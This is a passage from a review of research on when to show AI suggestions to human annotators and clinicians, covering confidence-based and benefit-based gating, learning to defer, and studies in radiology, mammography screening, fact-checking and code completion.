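A radiologist who ignores the overlap measures the AI's evidence as the log-odds of its prediction minus the log-odds of the condition's usual frequency. For example, if 15% of patients have a condition, a radiologist who notices a faint shadow might put the probability at 30%. The AI gives 40%, which looks like strong evidence because it is well above 15%. Treating the AI as fully independent would raise the radiologist's estimate to 62%. With the weights the team found, it would rise to about 40%.

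But the AI may have given 40% because of the same faint shadow. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the AI's number might not justify any increase. It could even justify a decrease, if a shadow like that usually leads the AI to give 60%. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, but the team calculated that a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

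Giving the AI too little weight can't cause this harm by itself. A radiologist who makes only that mistake still benefits, because their estimate moves in the right direction, though not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can move the estimate in the wrong direction. The team calculated that this would happen in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, the AI's help increased the average distance from the reference by 0.042 on a scale from zero to one, whereas perfect reasoning would have reduced it by 0.085.

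In another 25.1% of assessments, even a radiologist who ignored the overlap would have moved in the right direction without going too far, and the AI's help reduced the distance by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, such a radiologist would have moved in the right direction but possibly too far, and the distance grew by 0.032. The losses in the first and last groups roughly cancelled the gains in the second.

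This account fits the data better than the alternatives the team tested, but it is inferred from people's answers. It suggests that even a perfectly calibrated 40% prediction can mislead a radiologist who has already seen all the information the model used.

### Dividing the work between radiologists and AI

The team also worked out who should make each diagnosis: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's probabilities. They compared the three at each level of the AI's probability, counting a radiologist's time as $10 per patient.

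Even where the AI's help improved radiologists' assessments, the AI alone came closer to the reference answers. Radiologists did better than the AI when it was unsure. Radiologists with the AI's help took slightly longer than those without it. For cloudy areas in the lungs, under the best policy, the AI decides almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists take part in up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output.

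The evidence from radiology supports hiding uncertain suggestions more strongly than it supports showing confident ones. On confident items, showing a suggestion was better than showing none but worse than labelling the item automatically. The comparison with automatic labelling matters less where the rules require a person to decide.

The AI's advantage depends partly on the reference answers. CheXpert beat only 43% of radiologists, instead of 78%, when Agarwal and colleagues based the reference on the participants' own assessments, made with the clinical history but without the AI. They left out the assessments of the radiologist being tested. The pattern of help and harm was broadly the same under the alternative references, but the case for leaving confident diagnoses to the AI would be weaker if the AI were no better than a typical radiologist.

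Radiologists in the experiment also saw either all of the AI's probabilities or none of them within each set of patients, so it didn't test showing them selectively. If radiologists knew that the AI's output appeared only when it was confident, they might trust it more and take its absence as a sign of a difficult case.

### The cost of overruling a recommendation

Annotators may also follow a suggestion because they have an excuse if it turns out to be wrong, whereas they may have to explain a mistake they made by overruling it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this situation mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*.

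In their model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a content moderator, these might be removing a video and leaving it up. Removing a harmless video costs c₁, and leaving up a harmful one costs c₂. A moderator who cares only about these costs leaves the video up when the probability that it is harmful is at most

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Now suppose that the model recommends removal, and that the moderator expects an extra personal cost d if they leave the video up and it proves harmful. The threshold falls to

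c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + d)

If all three costs are equal, the threshold for removal falls to one-third. The moderator will then remove a video that they think has a 40% chance of being harmful after taking the model's information into account. The employer would prefer the video to stay up, because d is a cost only to the moderator.

Audits, fear of blame and loss aversion (feeling a loss more strongly than an equal gain) can all create such a cost. In the model, a person who treats the recommendation as the normal choice and feels losses twice as strongly as gains acts as if d equalled the cost of the mistake itself. A labelling company could accidentally create the same pressure by checking annotators' work only when they disagree with the model's suggestion.

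Adding a "don't know" option to a system that otherwise recommends one of two actions has two benefits. The person learns that the model's probability is somewhere in the middle, which a forced recommendation would hide. They also have no recommendation to overrule, so they go back to the threshold the employer wants. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if the person faces no added penalty when the system abstains, a suitable policy with this option does at least as well as both the person alone and the machine alone.

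Hiding suggestions is harder to justify when the system displays a probability, because the person then loses information. Someone who felt no pressure to agree would do worse without that probability. But a probability close to the threshold helps little in choosing an action, and the pressure to follow it can be just as strong as for one further away. Hiding a narrow band of scores around the threshold therefore removes more harm than help.

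One of their examples shows how wide the band might be. The person and the machine each hold half of the evidence, the two mistakes are equally bad, and wrongly overruling a "safe" recommendation adds a personal penalty as large as the harm from the mistake itself. The best band to hide, among those centred on 50%, runs from about 40% to 60%. It is narrower when the personal penalty is smaller, and disappears when there is no penalty.

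The example assumes that the person's evidence and the machine's are independent, as do several of the general results about where to set thresholds. The evidence used by radiologists and CheXpert clearly wasn't independent. The theoretical model also assumes that people correctly interpret a missing score as a middling one. It gives a reason why hiding uncertain suggestions could help, but an organisation would need to measure the pressure on its own annotators to know whether it does.

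### Breast screening in Germany

German breast screening has used a version of the confident-only policy. The PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read each woman's scans. If either found something suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

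The AI came from Vara, a Berlin company whose staff also worked on the study. It treated scans in three ways:

- It put a "normal" tag on the scans it found least suspicious, about 59% of those in the AI group. Radiologists could see the tag before they read the scan.
- It selected about 1.5% of scans as highly suspicious. The radiologist first read these without help, and an alert marking the suspicious area appeared only if they judged the scan to be clear.
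- It showed nothing on the remaining 39% or so.

When the model was confident, the system showed radiologists reassuring suggestions before they answered, but let them see warnings only after they had committed to an answer.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, and a larger share of those recalled had cancer. In the AI group, radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting an alert, although the second reader might have caught some of these anyway.

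About 0.6 of the extra cancer found per 1,000 women was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous. The rise in invasive cancers was smaller and could be due to chance. Longer follow-up will show how much of the increase is useful early detection and how much is overdiagnosis.

The comparison wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and the "normal" tag was already visible in their list of cases. Some read the tagged scans with the AI software, then read the rest in their usual program, which had better tools for examining and discussing suspicious scans. This moved women at higher risk into the control group.

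Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit while collecting data and had to change their analysis. They gave the most weight to comparisons between examinations that were similarly likely to end up in either group, given which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The adjustment made a large difference. Before it, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had more recalls than the control group, 44.5 against 38.4. A placebo test of the new method found a false effect of only 0.8%, but the interval ran from about −10% to +12%.

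Prospective evidence is scarce in this field. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found 13 large studies that met its criteria. Only two were randomised trials or evaluations of a working service, and the rest simulated the use of AI on old scans.

Radiologists in the control group saw no AI output, so the study compares a confident-only system with no suggestions. Even with a perfect adjustment, it couldn't show whether radiologists would have done better or worse with a suggestion on the uncertain 39%. The study does show that a screening service can run a confident-only system, and it gives good reason to think that confident suggestions can improve on the results of two radiologists working without help.

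### Slackening on confident suggestions

The main objection to the policy is that people stop looking carefully when they see a confident suggestion, a risk that applies to every policy that shows such suggestions. Radiologists in the German study spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. Some of that difference is reasonable, because scans the AI classifies as normal should be quicker to read. The team couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so nobody knows how long the same kind of scan takes without the tag.

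The cancers that the AI missed provide a more direct test. The software also scored the control group's scans, but the radiologists there did not see the results. Among women whose scans the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36 cancers found, so the tag may have led radiologists to overlook around 16.

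These raw counts are small, however, and have the same self-selection problem as the rest of the study. Radiologists in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of the women whose scans the AI classified as normal, 1.2% versus 1.1%, which is hard to reconcile with general carelessness. In more than half of the cases in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI software, so the other gave an opinion without seeing the tag.

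Supporters of the policy can also point out that the damage has a limit. An annotator who accepts every suggestion without looking produces the same labels as automatic labelling. That means 20 errors in 1,000 items where the model is 98% accurate, compared with 450 in 1,000 uncertain items where it is 55% accurate. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, almost the same as the 17.6% with radiologists reading them, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

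This answer works only if confident suggestions are accurate, and it addresses only the total number of errors. If the model's confident mistakes all involve one new kind of scam, inattentive annotators could miss nearly every example of it while overall accuracy stays high. An organisation also gains less by paying annotators to confirm confident labels when they check them less carefully.

The alerts in the German study may be one way to keep people's attention on the most serious items. Radiologists had to judge the scan before they could see an alert, so they couldn't just wait for the AI to point out a problem. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts that appeared and rejected the rest, so they weren't just deferring to the AI. The team will have a better idea of whether they were right to reject so many when it knows which of those women later developed cancer.

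## The case for choosing items by expected benefit instead of confidence

Supporters of choosing items by expected benefit object both to showing suggestions only where the model is uncertain and to showing them only where it is confident. They argue that the value of a suggestion also depends on what the annotator would have answered without it, and confidence describes only the model.

Suppose a model labels two groups of videos with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time on each. The first group contains familiar kinds of clickbait, which annotators judge correctly 90% of the time on their own. The second contains videos in a dialect that few annotators know well, and they judge only 50% of these correctly. Suppose also that a quarter of the annotators who would disagree with the model switch to its label when they see it, whether or not it is right. By the same calculation as for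 the wildlife photographs, showing suggestions lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on the first group and raises it by 5 on the second. A gate based only on confidence must show suggestions for both groups or neither, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

### Learning to defer

In research on learning to defer, a similar comparison determines whether the model or a person should label each item. Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag published the first training method that provably leads to the best division of items between the model and the person, given enough data. The method jointly trains a predictor to label items and a deferral rule to determine which items go to a person. It needs each training item's correct label and the answer a person gave without help.

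Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard version. The system computes a score for each possible label and one more for deferral, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log(share of the correct label) − k × log(share of deferral)

Here k is 1 if the person got the item right and 0 if they got it wrong. Every training item pushes up the score of its correct label, and the items that people got right also push up the deferral score. On a new item, the system takes the option with the highest score.

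With enough data, the shares become proportional to the chances of being right. For the clickbait in the example, the model's label gets a share of 0.7/1.9, or 37%, and deferral gets 0.9/1.9, or 47%, so the system defers. The ideal rule is to defer whenever

chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the model's best label is right

Under this rule, annotators would label the clickbait and the model would label the dialect videos. If people were equally accurate on every item, the rule would reduce to a single confidence threshold, as in Chow's rule, an older method.

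### Adding a third option

Learning to defer chooses between the model's label and a label from an unaided person. A suggestion system adds a third option, a label from a person who can see the model's label. For each kind of item, the best option is the most accurate of the three, after allowing for the cost of the annotator's time.

The third option can beat both others only if annotators can at least sometimes tell whether the model is right. Otherwise, a suggestion moves their accuracy part of the way towards the model's.

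Suppose the model and the annotators are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. Only the model is right on 18.75% of items, and only the annotator is right on another 18.75%. If annotators accept the model's label 60% of the time when only the model is right and 20% of the time when only they are right, their accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%, higher than either achieves alone.

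*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which the correct label depends on two facts. The model has access to only one and the person to only the other, so neither can label items reliably. Even a perfect deferral rule, which picks the right answer whenever the model or the person has it, fails on the items that both get wrong. Someone with both facts could label some of those items correctly.

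Standard methods leave out the third option, in which the person answers after seeing a suggestion, because they assume that a person's accuracy on each item is fixed. For instance, the cost function in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) counts the model's error if the model answers and the person's error if it defers. Training data for such a system contain only unaided answers, so they don't show how people would respond to a suggestion.

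*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes two effects of recommendations. The "triage effect" is the result a system would achieve if people followed every recommendation and, where none was given, answered as they do without the system. The "response effect" is the difference made by what people actually do, such as overruling a bad recommendation or ignoring a good one. Learning to defer optimises only the triage effect.

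*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) does include help for the person. Its method learns which expert should handle an item and what information that expert should receive, with a penalty for each. The paper shows that combining a routing method with a separate advice method can produce the wrong policy, so the system has to learn both together.

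### Predicting the benefit of each suggestion

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, study the case where a person always gives the final answer. For each item, they estimate

benefit = chance of an error without the suggestion − chance of an error with it

If an organisation can show suggestions on only some items, the best policy is to choose those with the largest positive benefit. Nobody can answer the same item for the first time both with and without help, so the method estimates the benefit using answers from different people. It trains one model to predict errors without the suggestion and another to predict errors with it.

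Giacchetta and colleagues first tested the method on answers from earlier experiments. In one set, people judged whether emails were fraudulent. Their accuracy was about 79% alone and 76% with the model's label on every email. With labels on only the roughly 30% of emails where the method predicted the most benefit, accuracy was about 81%. A gate that showed labels on the most uncertain emails never did better than showing none. In the other set, people sorted noisy images into 16 categories, and suggestions raised their accuracy from 77% to 85%. The benefit-based gate again beat the uncertain-only gate, except when both showed suggestions on at least 80% of images.

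These results favour predicted benefit over uncertainty, but the advantage on emails is fragile. The test set had only about 200 emails, and 30% was the best of nine limits the team tried. They also didn't test showing suggestions only when the model was confident, which might have done better on a task where suggestions were harmful overall.

The team then ran two experiments with 545 new participants, who each classified 20 items. The gate controlled when some participants saw suggestions, while the others requested suggestions themselves. The gate led to higher accuracy on images (80% compared with 77%) but made no significant difference on emails (82% compared with 83%). On the emails the gate selected, people followed 85% of the suggestions that appeared automatically and 96% of those they had requested.

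If the team had accepted the model's label on every email where the gate showed it, accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. By the three-option rule, an organisation free to automate should have labelled those emails automatically.

### Advice after a first answer

A gate can make a better prediction if it has the annotator's own judgment as an input. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 people to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. Each person judged 50 defendants, giving a first estimate for each. The gate then determined whether to show them an algorithm's estimate, and they could revise their own.

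Noti and Chen trained the gate on 6,250 unaided estimates from an earlier experiment. For each one, they recorded whether the algorithm's estimate was closer than the person's to what the defendant went on to do. They scored the new estimates as one minus the squared error, so an estimate of 30% scored 0.91 if the defendant complied and 0.51 if not.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
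|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the gate predicted that it would help | 0.781 |
| Only when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate | 0.825 |

The gate showed advice in 37% of cases and made the right choice about 74% of the time. Its advantage over constant advice was small but statistically significant. Random selection did worse than constant advice, so showing less advice was not enough to improve results. The last row is an upper limit that no real gate could reach, because it requires knowing the outcome. On this measure, which uses squared error, people with the gate did slightly worse than the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80. They did slightly better than the algorithm when Noti and Chen used the plain error instead.

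People also responded more strongly to occasional advice. When the algorithm's estimate differed from their own, they switched to that exact estimate 73.5% of the time with the gate, compared with 30.5% when they always saw it. Better timing can't explain all of this, since the figure was 68.3% for people who got advice at random. Within that random group, those who received less advice followed it more often.

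The gate also changed which mistakes people made. If estimates above 30% count as high risk, people who always saw the advice wrongly flagged 38% of the defendants who complied, while people with the gate wrongly flagged 23%. But people with the gate missed 51% of violations, compared with 42% for those who always saw the advice. A likely reason is that about 70% of defendants complied, so the lower of two estimates was usually closer to the outcome. A gate trained to predict which estimate is closer will therefore tend to show the algorithm's estimate when it is lower than the person's. A moderation team that considers missed violations worse than false alarms would need to define benefit so that missed violations count for more.

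Noti and Chen's experiment is good evidence that giving advice only in well-chosen cases can beat giving it every time. It doesn't show that predicted benefit is a better basis than confidence for choosing those cases, because the experiment didn't include a gate based on confidence.

### Estimating a person's chance of being right

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches more directly. Participants had to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts, such as age and occupation. They judged 20 people without help, and the system turned their answers into if–then rules, which the participants could correct. For each new case, the system applied these rules to the ten most similar past cases with known answers. It estimated the participant's accuracy as the share the rules got right, giving more weight to the closest matches.

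In a preliminary test with 30 participants, the team looked at cases where only the person or only the model was right. Comparing their estimated accuracies identified the right one in 76.4% of these cases, while trusting the model whenever its confidence exceeded 70% did so in 66.7%.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants and used a model that was right 70% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
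|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% |
| The model's label and confidence on every case | 72.0% |
| The label, with estimates of the model's and the participant's accuracy | 75.8% |
| The label at once if the model was likelier to be right, otherwise only after a first answer | 76.7% |
| The label only if the model was likelier to be right, with an explanation on every case | 75.4% |

Only the version that delayed some labels did significantly better than showing the model's confidence. The version that hid them most resembled a benefit-based gate. On cases where the system rated the participant above the model but the hidden label was correct, participants did worse than those who could see the label. Delaying the label still makes people think for themselves first and lets them correct a mistake afterwards, but it doesn't save any time.

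Ma and colleagues' main experiment showed confidence on every case and didn't use it to hide any labels. None of these studies compared a group of people working with a benefit-based gate to a comparable group working with a confidence-based one. The evidence that benefit is the better criterion comes from analysing answers people had already given.

### Suggestions about what people don't know

Another way to increase the benefit is to change what the suggestion is based on. In McLaughlin and Spiess's experiment, 1,083 people each made 25 decisions about whether to hire invented applicants. Participants could see which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Both affected whether the applicant was good. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Participants could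 always consult a chart of the whole applicant pool. The best strategy using only the job or only the personality type would be right 76% of the time.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess for all applicants | 76.2% |
| The same, but none for two of the five personality types | 78.8% |
| The algorithm's best guess for sales and communications applicants | 81.6% |
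| The same, but none for two of the five personality types | 80.1% |

The most successful algorithm left engineers out of its calculations, on the assumption that people already knew to hire them. This changed its advice for only one personality type, from "hire" to "don't hire", yet people's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The new advice was wrong for engineers of that type, but participants often overruled it.

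The table also shows that withholding recommendations for two personality types raised accuracy by 2.6 points with the ordinary algorithm, but made no clear difference with the one designed around people's knowledge. The best result came from an algorithm that made a recommendation for every applicant, so the experiment supports tailoring suggestions more strongly than it supports withholding some of them.

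The task made tailoring unusually easy, because McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly which facts each side had. A moderation team might know that annotators can't see an account's history and base suggestions on that, but it would rarely know everything an annotator notices in a video.

### Collecting unaided answers and keeping them current

Training a model to choose items by expected benefit requires answers that people gave without seeing a suggestion. An organisation that already shows suggestions on every item has no such answers, and can collect them only by hiding the suggestions on some items. It also needs correct labels to check the answers against.

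Small benefits are hard to measure because each is a difference between two error rates. With 100 answers given with suggestions, 100 given without, and accuracy around 80%, the standard error of the difference is nearly 6 points, larger than many of the effects in these experiments. A gate that acts on poor estimates can do worse than never showing suggestions. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the extra error is at most the square root of the share of items with suggestions, multiplied by the typical error in the estimated benefit. If the estimates are typically off by 10 points and a quarter of items carry suggestions, the gate could add up to 5 points of error.

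The training data also go out of date. DeepMind's fact-checkers became more accurate with practice, so a gate trained on their early answers would have kept showing quotations that no longer helped. Suggestions can also change the answers people give before seeing the next one. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people without advice gave 10.5% of defendants a risk of zero, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never gave that answer, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving it in their own first estimates. People with the gate still gave it for 11.0% of defendants. "Unaided" answers from annotators who have seen thousands of suggestions may therefore partly reflect the model's influence.

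A person's accuracy can even change within a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system adjusts its deferral rule as a person's recent record changes. They tested it on the recorded answers of three image annotators whose accuracy had drifted. Compared with standard learning to defer, it raised overall accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. The system can measure a person's accuracy only on the items it sends them, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect that a tired person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring some items just to check for recovery.

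Annotators may not trust a system that grades them this way. When Ma and colleagues showed participants estimates of their own accuracy, about 23% doubted the estimates. In a later paper, *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), Ma, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this doubt made the method less effective, and they worry that using the interface to steer people could reduce their autonomy.

### Using acceptance as a substitute

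Most suggestion tools can record whether people accept each suggestion, which is much cheaper than collecting unaided answers. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used such records from GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as programmers type. They aimed to save programmers' time, and calculated that a suggestion is worth showing only if the chance of acceptance is at least

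(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it)

If checking takes 4 seconds, waiting takes 1, writing takes 35 and editing takes 10, the threshold is 5/25, or 20%. The team couldn't estimate these times well, so their gate relied on the predicted chance of acceptance alone.

They tested it on past data from 535 programmers, who had accepted about a fifth of roughly 169,000 suggestions. On the test portion, the gate could have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. But it would also have hidden about one in five of the suggestions they had accepted. A more cautious setting would have hidden 25.3% of all suggestions and about 6% of the accepted ones. They didn't test whether either setting would help programmers finish their work faster.

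Acceptance also depends on what the person is doing at the time. The team had a record of what a separate group of 21 programmers were doing, such as thinking or checking code, when each suggestion appeared. Adding this information raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 61.9% to 83.6%. An ordinary tool has no such record, so it may hide a useful suggestion because the person ignored similar ones while busy.

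*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) considers both whether advice is accurate and whether the person will accept it. Its system, TeamRules, learns simple rules for giving advice and shows the advice only if the person has at least a 50% chance of accepting it. During training, mistakes count for more on items where the person would probably accept the advice. Training also penalizes the system each time it contradicts the person, to reflect the effort of reconsidering an answer. If that penalty equals the penalty for a wrong decision, the system should give no advice.

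Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules only on simulated people, and for the main results they assumed perfect knowledge of what each person would accept. These are the error rates on a set of loan decisions, with no penalty for contradicting the person:

| When the simulated person accepts advice | No advice | Advice on every item | Advice based on past decisions | TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
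| Where they are inaccurate | 22.9% | 10.0% | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| Mostly where they are inaccurate | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.5% | 21.1% |
| Where they are accurate | 22.0% | 41.2% | 25.2% | 22.0% |

The system's main benefit was avoiding harm to people who use advice badly. In the middle row, which is probably the most realistic, predicting acceptance reduced errors by only 0.4 points compared with using past decisions alone. A real system would also sometimes mispredict what people will accept.

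A gate designed only to maximize acceptance has a worse problem, because people readily accept suggestions that add very little. For 164 programming problems, Mozannar and colleagues cut the correct solution off at every possible point and used a model that predicts acceptance to choose which version to suggest. Once the programmer's file already contained a line or more of the solution, the model often chose a fragment. On more than 60 problems, its choice ended within the first fifth of the solution, and on at least 40 it was only the first word or symbol. Some of this may reflect the short suggestions in Copilot's data, but a short fragment is also less likely to contain anything a programmer would reject.

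In labelling, the equivalent of a short fragment is a label that the annotator would have given anyway. A gate that selects the suggestions most likely to be accepted would show many of these, along with wrong labels that annotators find convincing, and would hide corrections that they tend to resist. To distinguish useful suggestions from those that are just easy to accept, the organisation has to know what the annotator would have answered without them, so it still needs the unaided answers that acceptance data were supposed to replace.

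## The case for treating all items alike

Gates based on benefit need answers that people gave without help, and gates based on confidence need a threshold. Two simpler policies need no rule for choosing items. One shows every suggestion with a calibrated probability and lets annotators decide how much weight to give it. The other hides each suggestion until the annotator has answered, then lets them revise their answer.

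Supporters of showing everything argue that a gate discards information. A sensible person can ignore a suggestion marked "52%", so they should never do worse with the number than without it, though real people may not be so sensible. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a way to test the argument by measuring a single curve. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment with CheXpert.

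### Accuracy as a function of the displayed probability

Suppose annotators judge whether statements are true, and for each statement they see an AI's calibrated probability x that it is true. V(x) is the share of statements they judge correctly when they see x. For example, V(0.5) is their accuracy when the AI rates a statement as equally likely to be true or false, and V(0.9) is their accuracy when it rates a statement as 90% likely to be true.

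If a system hides the scores for a group of statements, annotators can know at most what share of that group is true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky assume that annotators then perform as well as they would if the screen showed that share as the AI's probability. This assumption lets the researchers predict the result of any policy from one curve, without running a new experiment for each policy.

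In an invented example, the AI gives half of the statements a 50% chance of being true and the other half a 90% chance. Let V(p) be annotators' accuracy when all they know about a statement is that it has probability p of being true, with V(0.5) at 62% and V(0.9) at 86%. If annotators see the scores, their average accuracy is 74%. If the system hides the scores, they know only that 70% of the statements are true, so their accuracy is V(0.7). Hiding the scores lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points if V(0.7) is 70%, but raises it by 4 points if V(0.7) is 78%.

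A curve is convex if a straight line between any two of its points never passes below the curve. The 74% in the example lies on the line between V(0.5) and V(0.9), so a convex curve can't be higher than 74% at 0.7. In general, convexity means that

average of V(x) ≥ V(average of x)

For an ideal reasoner whose own evidence is independent of the AI's given the true answer, the curve is convex, so showing every score is at least as good as hiding any of them.

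The same curve shows when automatic labelling is better than any display. The AI's label is correct with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At x = 0.9, automatic labelling would be correct 90% of the time, compared with 86% for the annotators in the example.

### The shapes that favour a gate

Two other shapes of the curve correspond to the two confidence-based gates. If people work hard when the AI is at 50% but ease off as soon as it leans either way, V can have a hump in the middle. Hiding the middling scores, as the confident-only policy does, then raises accuracy. CheXpert's middling probabilities harmed radiologists' performance, which suggests a curve of this kind.

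If people respond too weakly to extreme scores, V can instead bend downwards towards both ends. The best policy is then to show middling scores and hide the exact values of confident ones, which resembles the uncertain-only policy. But this policy still tells annotators whether the AI leans towards "true" or "false" on the confident items. Showing nothing on those items would remove that information, and the shape of V may not justify doing so.

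### An experiment with fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured the curve with 1,501 people recruited online in July 2024. Each judged 30 statements from a Wikipedia-based database of about 42,000, of which 65% were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, and the team calibrated its scores against the known answers. Participants could look things up, earned more for accurate answers and learned the right answer after each statement.

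When people saw the AI's score on every item, they were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. The difference was much larger on some items. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, much better than a coin flip. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to accept the AI's label. The measured curve of people's accuracy against the AI's probability was approximately convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity.

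The team used the curve to predict the accuracy of several policies, then tested them on a new group in September 2024. Each participant judged eight statements under each of five policies.

| Policy | Estimate from the first group | Result in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels confident items; annotators see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI labels confident items; annotators see no individual probabilities on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
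| Annotators label everything and see every probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Annotators label everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Annotators label everything and see no individual probabilities | 67.3% | 68.9% |

People who saw no individual probabilities still saw the average for the items they were judging, such as 57% for the uncertain ones. In the fourth policy, the screen showed 24%, 57% or 81%, depending on whether the AI's score was low, medium or high.

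If people have to label every item, the experiment supports showing them the AI's scores, which raised accuracy by 3.5 points over showing none. Showing three levels instead of exact figures worked just as well. But if the organisation can label items automatically, showing everything is a poor choice, because it was 2.6 points less accurate than the best policy and about a point less accurate than using the AI alone.

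The predictions were least accurate for people who saw no individual scores. These people did 1.6 points better than the curve implied, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people. The method's assumption is therefore not exactly right, but the error didn't change the ranking of the policies that mattered.

### Why the best policy looks like uncertain-only

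The most accurate policy let the AI label the items it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's suggestions. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the items this way. Showing the suggestions added just 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance, so the result gives little support to the uncertain-only policy.

The curve is nearly flat between about 0.4 and 0.67, so people were about as accurate when they saw 45% as when they saw 60%. Replacing each score with the group's average therefore hardly lowered their accuracy.

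The second group's results also show where the scores helped when people labelled everything.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy without individual scores | Accuracy with the three-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 61% | 73% |
| 40% to 68% | 64% | about 64% |
| Above 68% | 74% | 78% |

The suggestions helped on items where the AI was confident and had no effect where it was uncertain. The gain was largest when the AI leaned towards "false", perhaps because people who knew that most statements were true needed a reason to reject one.

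Nobody in the experiment labelled every item with a confidence-based gate, but the curve gives a rough idea of how accurate they would have been. A confident-only gate that hid scores between 40% and 68% would reveal more than the three-level display and less than the full scores, so its predicted accuracy is between 73.2% and 73.5%. An uncertain-only gate that hid scores outside that range would mix statements the AI thought true with those it thought false. The reported averages imply an accuracy of around 68% for this gate, hardly better than showing nothing. In this task, the uncertain-only policy was a good choice only when the AI labelled the confident items itself.

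The result may not apply to every labelling task. People's own evidence was only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones), partly because they could search the web and GPT-4o could not. A moderator who watches the same video as the model shares much more of its evidence, as the radiologists did with CheXpert.

### Reduced effort and overconfidence

Showing confident scores made people spend less time on statements. In the first group, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. Some of that difference could be because the statements were easier, so the second group's comparison is more informative. In that group, showing the scores cut the average time per statement from about 48 seconds to 45. The reduction was 7 seconds where the AI's probability was above 75%, but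 only 1 second where it was between 25% and 75%.

The lost effort did little harm. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated how often people would have reached the right answer from their own evidence, without the AI's score. Showing the scores lowered that rate by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as probably false and made almost no difference on the others. The researchers contrast this with a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which more precise AI assessments cut effort by nearly 40% and lowered overall accuracy. Their own participants were paid for each correct answer and got immediate feedback, which gave them two reasons to keep trying that many annotators lack.

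People's overconfidence in their own judgment was a bigger problem. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. The team calculated that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate their own evidence. The team suggests that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overestimate themselves.

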